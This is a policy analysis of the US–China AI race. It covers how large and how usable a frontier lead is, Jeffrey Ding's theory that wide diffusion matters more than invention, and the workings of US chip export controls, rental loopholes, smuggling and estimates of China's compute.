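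Graylin also points to how quickly abilities spread, saying that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Chinese models came within a few per cent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. Some tests found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was as good as Mythos at cybersecurity tasks, and unauthorised people had reportedly got into Mythos itself.

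This evidence has weaknesses. Graylin's figure for the gap dates from the spring, and common estimates are now longer. The Mythos case shows an ability passing from one American company to another, which is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese company could build it. But if an American company sells the ability to the public, foreign hackers can use it without building it themselves, so a country can have the best models and still have no ability that its rivals lack. Anthropic avoided this problem by limiting Mythos to selected partners, but only until OpenAI released its own model.

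Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models, and that Washington could stop much of this. That may be right, but by September the Trump administration had not imposed sanctions on the Chinese companies it accused of distillation, partly because Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American weapons need, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A 12- to 24-month lead would therefore require a policy that the United States has so far been unwilling to pursue.

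### Using a lead before it runs out

A country also has to put its lead to use. It has a new ability to itself for roughly the length of its lead, plus the time its rival needs to put a new model to work, minus the time the leading country needs to do the same.

Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a Chinese agency needs four months to put a model into service. If an American agency needs two months, it will have the new ability to itself for eight months. If it needs 12 months, the Chinese agency will have the ability two months earlier, even though Chinese models are worse.

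Graylin writes that the American military can take more than twelve months to approve a model for national security work, and cites reports that it planned its recent operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Anthropic thinks the Chinese government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. If both are right, the United States could lose much of the benefit of a lead to its own slow approval process. Faster progress in AI would not solve this, because it would make each month of lead more valuable without speeding up approval.

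Approval is easier to speed up than the other things a country needs to benefit from a model. Bauschard points out that a country whose model scores well on a test still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the crews before it has drones. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races with China, including bringing AI into national security organisations, bringing it into the economy and shaping the technology that other countries use. Being first at the frontier does not decide who wins these races.

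Anthropic has a similar list, made up of what it calls intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster, but it ranks intelligence first because better models also attract more users and customers. This argument has some support, since by Anthropic's account businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. Graylin, by contrast, thinks that as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage will pass to whoever uses them most effectively.

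### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wants democracies to be as far ahead as possible but doesn't specify how large a lead they need. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policy that the unspoken answer is that more is always better.

Qian thinks the reason is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently scored well behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. But Americans who worry about China also count its engineers, electricity and data as advantages, and Qian argues that none of these would help Chinese frontier models much during a slowdown. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power does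 not replace missing chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material.

If these worries rather than the gap itself determine how safe Americans feel, no lead will be large enough to satisfy them. Qian's point is strong about frontier models. Someone who believes national power comes mostly from wide use could still reasonably worry about China's factories and engineers, but a longer lead in models would be a poor remedy for that.

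The usefulness of a lead is easier to judge when the lead has a specific purpose, such as safety. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland says the American lead is "nowhere near that long" and thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China rather than a larger lead.

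Smaller precautions would cause much less delay. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Even by Graylin's low estimate, the American lead is just about long enough to absorb that delay. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. In this view, Chinese companies might catch up with the frontier but would have more trouble advancing it on their own.

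Nobody seems to have worked out how long a lead must be to bring economic or military advantage. Anthropic says the United States could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months and would benefit greatly from it, but does not show that six months would be too little. Bauschard would first ask which ability the leader has, whether it works outside tests and whether the other side can counter it. These are better questions than how many months the lead lasts, but they are much harder to answer from public information.

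Too large a lead may also be dangerous. A 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. Beijing's first response to Amodei's essay was discouraging, as it called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

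## How wide use could become national power

Anthropic and Amodei expect the country with the best models to pull ahead, whereas the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks wide use has historically mattered more. In a South China Morning Post interview, which Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) partly reproduces, Ding contrasts an "innovation sprint" towards AGI with a "diffusion marathon". Believers in the sprint expect it to end within a few years. In the marathon, the two countries work AI into their economies over decades, with no obvious end.

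### Ding's theory and the older one

Scholars of great-power politics have usually explained the rise of dominant countries by leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as textiles in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second. In this view, a country that nearly monopolises innovation in such an industry grows faster than its rivals and turns the wealth into power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view. A government that accepts it will train brilliant scientists, fund cutting-edge research and try to stop inventions from leaking abroad.

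Ding thinks this advice is wrong for general-purpose technologies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he compares AI with electric vehicles. AI is changing how companies build and run electric vehicles, but progress in electric vehicles does little to advance AI. He therefore thinks China's success with electric vehicles, though impressive, is weak evidence about its long-run economic position.

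The theory is roughly that a general-purpose technology is too broad for any country to keep to itself, so several advanced economies get it at about the same time. They then differ in how many of their firms, including small firms outside the main technology hubs, learn to use it well. The country whose firms do this best has higher productivity in most industries, not just a few, for decades. Its larger and more efficient economy then supports its military and diplomatic influence.

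Some evidence supports the first step. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93% of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) came from knowledge that originated abroad. Ding also said that innovation and diffusion often go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it. The theory matters most when they do not go together. Ding added that the theory has less bearing on military power than on growth.

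### What the three industrial revolutions are supposed to show

The leading-sector account credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to its dominance of new industries and to great inventors such as James Watt. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview transcript, Ding replies that France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. Britain's advantage was that far more of its people understood applied mechanics well enough to install, repair and adapt machines, so mechanisation spread through one industry after another.

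The second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1913, is perhaps the best evidence for Ding's argument. Germany was the scientific leader in chemicals, a new industry, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. Yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread widely because the country trained many more mechanical engineers.

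The third case is a transition that did not happen. In the 1980s many American commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States, because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductor components. Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in the industries that used it heavily, and its overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. The case is useful evidence because the leading-sector theory predicted the wrong result.

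In a podcast transcript from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding says the book examines only how technology would have made Britain a great power, if technology was the driving force. It does not try to explain everything behind Britain's rise.

### Ordinary engineers

Ding argues that some countries spread technology better because of their skill infrastructure, his term for the education and training that widen the pool of people who can apply a general-purpose technology. In 19th-century Britain this included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and in the late 20th-century United States it included computer science degrees. Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most".

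In Ding's theory, training supplies the workers that firms need and turns techniques developed at one firm into standard practice that others can learn from a course. Private firms tend to train too little because a trained worker may leave for a competitor, so there is a case for public money. But Ding distrusts central direction. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum, while American universities each developed their own and American firms could also hire programmers from around the world.

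By June 2026 Ding had a more concrete idea of the ordinary AI engineer, whom he described in an interview with the bank UBS as a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's own data and show how it would fit into a particular company's work. He would judge a country by how many such people it has and pay little attention to how good the best ones are. He also looks at whether firms have common standards for their data and how easily knowledge moves between universities and industry.

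### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is strong at producing new technology but weak at spreading it. The concept is based on the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than the United States but failed to spread much of what it invented. Observers who looked only at Soviet research overestimated how long the country could keep rising. In his 2024 journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding argues that people who assess China's rise are making the same mistake.

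The main evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted some of the 2020 indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. China's average ranking was 13.8 on innovation, close to America's 11.9. China averaged 47.2 on diffusion and the United States 26.9.

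Other figures in the Senate testimony are consistent with this. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding also counted the universities where at least one researcher had published at a leading AI conference, as a rough measure of where a student could learn AI engineering. The United States had 159 in 2020 and 2021, and China had 29.

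There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. By Ding's measure the United States also has a diffusion deficit, ranking about 15 places worse on diffusion than on innovation, though China's gap is more than twice as large. The result depends on how Ding himself sorted the indicators into innovation and diffusion. The university count may miss Chinese technical colleges that train many competent people but publish nothing. All the figures predate AI Plus, and the information technology index dates from 2017.

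Ding has since held to this conclusion. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was too early to say whether China would adopt AI well at scale, and that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud services. In the 2026 interview with UBS, he said the United States had a "much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China came out ahead. Chinese firms are slow to digitise their records and less willing to pay for language models. DeepSeek's success is consistent with the theory, since a country with excellent laboratories and poor adoption has what Ding calls a diffusion deficit.

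Ding, the leading theorist of wide use, therefore does not think China is winning, although it is famous for emphasising wide use. He also criticised Beijing's method, telling China Leadership Monitor that central planning can build high-speed rail but works much less well for general-purpose technologies, because small and medium-sized firms have to find their own reasons to adopt them. If he is right, the 70% and 90% targets in AI Plus could raise the official penetration rate without raising productivity much.

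He also criticizes Washington, comparing the Trump administration's remedies for slow adoption to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He worries most about restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education, because they reduce the supply of engineers. He thinks the export controls come from the leading-sector view, which gives priority to keeping inventions from spreading abroad.

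### When a weaker model brings the larger gain

A simple calculation can compare the effects of a better model and wider use. Suppose AI's only benefit is saving working time. The share of working time a country saves is then the product of three fractions: the share of its work that the model can help with, the share of that work in which people use it (adoption), and the fraction of time it saves on each task. The numbers below are invented.

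| Case | Share of work | Adoption | Saving per task | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, wide use | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Stronger model, narrow use | 40% | 20% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Extra tasks that only the stronger model can do | 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The same extra tasks, with low adoption | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.4% |

The country with the stronger model gains less, even though its model is better on both factors that depend on the model, because it uses AI half as much as the other country. It would need to raise adoption from 20% to 25% to match the other country's gain.

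The stronger model produces the larger gain if it can do work that the weaker one cannot. Suppose it can also take over whole projects that make up another 10% of the country's work, saving 80% of the time they take. At the same 20% adoption, this adds 1.6 points and brings the total saving to 4.0%. The country with the weaker model would have to use it in 53% of the possible cases to match that.

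However, the new tasks only help if people hand them to the model. If firms trust it with 5% of these projects, the total is 2.8% and the weaker model is still ahead. The break-even point is 7.5%, so a model that does something valuable and entirely new doesn't need much adoption to make up for narrow use elsewhere.

The weaker model would also save less working time if everyone used it wherever it could help: 7.5%, compared with 20% for the stronger one. Wider use therefore helps most early on, when adoption is low. Once both countries use AI nearly everywhere, only better models or better ways of using them can add more. By then, though, the country with the weaker model may well have caught up, since good models spread.

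The calculation also shows why Ding talks about decades. He puts China's economy at around 65% of America's. If China got the 3.0% gain and the United States the 2.4% gain, China's economy would grow to about 65.4% of America's, which would hardly change the balance of power. If AI brought both countries those gains every year for 30 years, the figure would reach about 77%.

This arithmetic doesn't account for how the three factors influence each other. Firms use reliable models more, and widespread use shows developers what to fix. The arithmetic also treats AI as a way to do existing work faster, so it leaves out faster research and, with it, the growing lead that Anthropic expects.

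### How far three cases can carry the theory

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the winning country differed from the others in many ways besides its engineers. In 1900, for instance, the United States had a much larger home market than Germany. The reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Asia Policy with a reply from Ding, are mostly favorable to his book but raise objections of this kind.

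David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it can match America's total output with only a quarter of the income per person. Kang also cites a figure from Ding's own book, that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from total factor productivity, which suggests China has been quite good at absorbing technology.

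Ding replies that power depends on both size and efficiency, since a large poor country must spend much of its output supporting its own people. Japan was a real challenger, with an economy that reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s and income per person that reached about 85%. He says China has further to go than Japan did at its peak, especially in efficiency. This answers the claim that Japan was no test of the theory, but Japan's smaller population could still explain why it never overtook the United States. With or without good diffusion, it would have had to become far richer per person than the United States to do so.

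Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to methods that try to identify them early, for example by counting how many different fields of technology appear in patents that mention the new one. The objection is now much weaker for AI, which is already used in fields as different as medicine, mathematics and car manufacturing.

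The hindsight problem is more serious for the institutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to tell a good training system from a bad one before anyone knows the result. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this. He says that training changed in form, from evening lectures to university degrees, but kept the same function, and that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands. That is little help in judging now whether American community colleges or China's new AI degrees will work better.

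The book also includes a statistical test that compares software engineering skills with the spread of computers across a wider group of countries. Wei and Solingen treat it as a check on whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. In his Senate testimony, Ding cited a study in which signs that information about new technology was spreading, such as the number of books about it, tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did. Both the test and the study support the link between spreading a technology and growth, but they don't test whether that link decides which country becomes dominant.

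### Whether AI will take decades

Electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first electric dynamo. At first, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with a dynamo but kept the same shafts and belts to drive the machines, which gained them little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own power supply and rearranged the factory. In terms of the calculation above, adoption rose long before the saving per task did. Computers followed a similar pattern. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s.

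AI seems to be spreading much faster. CSIS reports Microsoft's claim that no general-purpose technology has ever spread so quickly. If the lag shrinks from 40 years to five, much of Ding's advice about patient investment in education would no longer help, because the contest would be over before the students graduated.

Ding does not think it will shrink that much. He distinguishes between trying a tool and building it into work, and told UBS that surveys in which 90% of firms say they use AI are close to meaningless. He would rather look at whether firms outside the technology industry are hiring machine-learning engineers, and at how much text their models process, though that is also a rough measure. He also thinks an accident that destroyed public trust could slow everything down, as happened with nuclear power.

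The distinction is sound, and it is a good reason to be wary of Microsoft's claim. An office worker who uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is rather like the factory owner who installed a dynamo but kept the old belts. But in the past people had to work out how to reorganize work themselves, by trial and error, and AI might help with that.

American security experts have a more radical objection, that AI will improve itself so quickly that one country gains a decisive advantage before diffusion matters. In the 2024 interview with EIG, Ding called this a conjecture and replied that people would still have to supervise and deploy the systems. He admitted that everyone in the debate was guessing, and asked only that policymakers take the historical view seriously alongside the view from inside the laboratories. METR's later finding that AI is speeding up AI research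 makes self-improvement harder to treat as conjecture. The finding is weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital or a parts supplier can change the way it works, which is what Ding was talking about.

### Whether AI replaces the engineers

The skills objection is more fundamental because it concerns the theory's mechanism. Earlier technologies needed many skilled people to spread them, since steam engines could not train mechanics and computers could not write their own software. AI can do some of this work itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, by replacing workers and copying itself, might become the main driver of its own diffusion. Ding's reply to the reviewers focused on other matters.

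The interviewer Cardiff Garcia had asked Ding a version of the question the year before, remarking that ten years earlier everyone was supposed to learn to code, and now people said AI would make coding obsolete. Ding agreed that the useful skills might include creativity, some knowledge of the humanities and the ability to communicate clearly with AI agents. He said he concentrated on engineering because it turns good practice into standard methods that other people can follow. By 2026 he also counted the hiring of specialists in prompt writing and human-machine interaction as a sign that a firm was adopting AI seriously.

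This saves the theory by making it broader, but also less informative. If the skill that matters could be almost anything, we can no longer learn much about which country will do well by counting the universities that can train AI engineers. The developer Ding described to UBS, who adapts an open model to a company's data, does a fairly well-defined software job, and AI agents are getting good at such jobs.

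Even so, agents can't easily supply everything that firms need. Someone has to know which part of the business is worth changing, have the authority to change it and answer for the result if it goes wrong. The company's records also have to be digital, an area where Ding sees China as weak. His theory would still hold in a changed form, with managers and orderly data taking over part of the role he gives to engineers.

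If agents take over most of the engineering, a country short of engineers could make up for the shortage by running more agents, as long as it had the chips. The supply of compute would then matter much more for diffusion than it does in Ding's account, because a data centre takes a year or two to build, while a system for training engineers takes decades.

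## How US chip controls work and how much compute China has

A country needs more chips to run more agents, but China cannot freely buy the most powerful ones. The US government has restricted their sale to Chinese customers since 2022, and more recently the Chinese government has kept out some chips that the US government was willing to sell. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring more into China, so nobody knows exactly how much compute China has.

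### What the rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. Exporters of controlled items must apply to BIS for a licence. For most advanced chips bound for China, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can restrict chips that a factory in Taiwan makes for a customer in China.

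The first BIS rules, in October 2022, covered chip manufacturing as well as finished chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Otherwise, Chinese companies could have built their own chips from imported parts. BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Since November 2026 the rules have also covered remote access, in which a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network.

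### How BIS classifies a chip

BIS relies mainly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The legal text, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length, leaving out any speed the chip gains by skipping zeros.

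Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit or 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,840, equivalent to 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

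| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 296 | 1,980 |
| TPP | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by buying more small, efficient chips.

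A second category, which also requires a licence for China, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to stay below these limits.

The H200 is at 3.3 times the main threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at almost ten times, which is true only of the lower threshold of 1,600.

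TPP does not measure memory, which is a serious weakness because the speed of a large model often depends more on memory than on processing power. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. BIS controls separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, but it exempts memory already packaged with a processor.

### From the first rule to the H200

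The 2022 rule limited both a chip's performance and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. Chinese developers trained models on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and added the density test, as described in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and Nvidia then designed the H20. BIS also began to require licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country.

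In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. "Diffusion" here meant the spread of chips and models between countries, rather than their use within one. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world except 18 close allies, and capped what most other countries could buy. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

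A second January 2025 rule concerned Chinese companies that have foreign factories make the chips they design. BIS told factories to assume that any advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised designer vouched that it was not, or the chip had fewer than about 30 billion transistors.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge. By the summer the government was letting sales resume.

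In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

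To export these chips to China, the seller must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, and Washington collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

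Between October 2023 and January 2026, the limit for chip sales to China rose from just above the H20 to well above the H200. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Washington continued to refuse licences for the Blackwell generation that followed it. The January rule did not cover chips that Chinese companies buy for their data centres abroad, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for those sales.

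Some sellers were unsure about such purchases after the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). (D:5 is the American government's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.)

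### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from chips they could not buy. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

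BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or H200s, at 15,840 TPP each. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between them. If a data centre will not tell the supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a Chinese company.

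The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. It formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for foreign factories to clear Chinese-designed chips on their own.

The rule has at least two large gaps. It does not restrict renting chips in data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest relevant sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance. BIS will have to decide how much of ByteDance's computing there is used for recommendations,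 and how to check.

The legal basis for restricting remote access may be weak. BIS argues that its 2023 wording, which covered exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, already included chips that such a company mainly uses remotely, so some past rentals may have broken the law. But BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that support suggests the agency had thought it needed a new law.

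The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, on the blog of the supplier Introl. The bill will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it by early January. Members have also proposed bills to prevent the diversion of chips and chipmaking machines, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Washington Sun reported that in early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

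Enforcement is uncertain too. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will do so energetically. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will consider.

### What Beijing lets in

Even when the United States licenses a chip for export, China can still block its import. Beijing appears to control imports through meetings with large buyers, informal guidance and case-by-case approval, and does not seem to have published import rules comparable to the American export rules.

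When Trump allowed H200 sales, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and why. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. In January 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba and others that they could prepare orders. In February Nvidia had its first US licence, for a small number of H200s, but did not know whether China would admit them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In March Nvidia said it had clearance from both governments.

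Even so, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s by May. The Commerce Department had by then approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wanted them to buy from domestic chipmakers, and it reportedly feared that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because every chip had to pass through the United States so that Washington could test it and collect its 25%.

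Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping them and did not include any in its forecast.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

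A stock of 600,000 H200s provides nearly as much compute as smugglers brought into China up to the end of 2025, according to the central estimate. At least part of China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice, made while Chinese companies were asking for more chips.

### The routes that remain

Chinese companies buy Chinese-made chips, mainly from Huawei, and get foreign compute in three ways: licensed imports, renting abroad and smuggling. Licensed imports have been small, and Nvidia's halt suggests they will stay small for now.

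Renting grew much larger, and ChinaTalk estimates that it provided about a fifth of all the compute available to China in November 2026. Because rented chips sit in big clusters, they made up about a third of what Chinese laboratories could use to train their most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Most of the sites ChinaTalk identified are in Johor. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

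The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, while licensed sales to China at October's rate would bring in about $10 billion. Kress expected the rule to have no effect on Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

ChinaTalk has also modelled how far the rule will set back China's supply of compute for advanced training. By the end of 2028, each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops would put that supply a little over a month behind where it would otherwise be. Stopping half would put it five or six months behind. About half the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about the share stopped, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many operators evade the rule.

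Smuggling is the hardest of the three to measure. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute at the time. Much of the evidence comes from indictments and press reports, which cover only detected smuggling.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch thinks the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

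These estimates cover different things:

| Source | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | Smuggled chips only | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | All chips in China plus rented ones | About 2.8 million |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | All chips in China plus rented ones | 4.6 million, of which 1 million rented |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented chips only | About 1.2 million |

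ChinaTalk reached its figure of 2.8 million in two ways. One author added up every chip that China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and another worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. They compared results only after both had finished, which makes the figure more credible, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses confidence in it only to within an order of magnitude. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute came from renting. By November, it had a new model and had lowered that estimate to a fifth.

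The Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million rented, according to a summary of its study by the Russian technology site ServerNews. If the November rule works, much of that rented compute will not become available to China.

### Each country's share of the world's compute

In October 2026 Epoch estimated that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch traced the chips using customs records from around the world and data on domestic production, then converted them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

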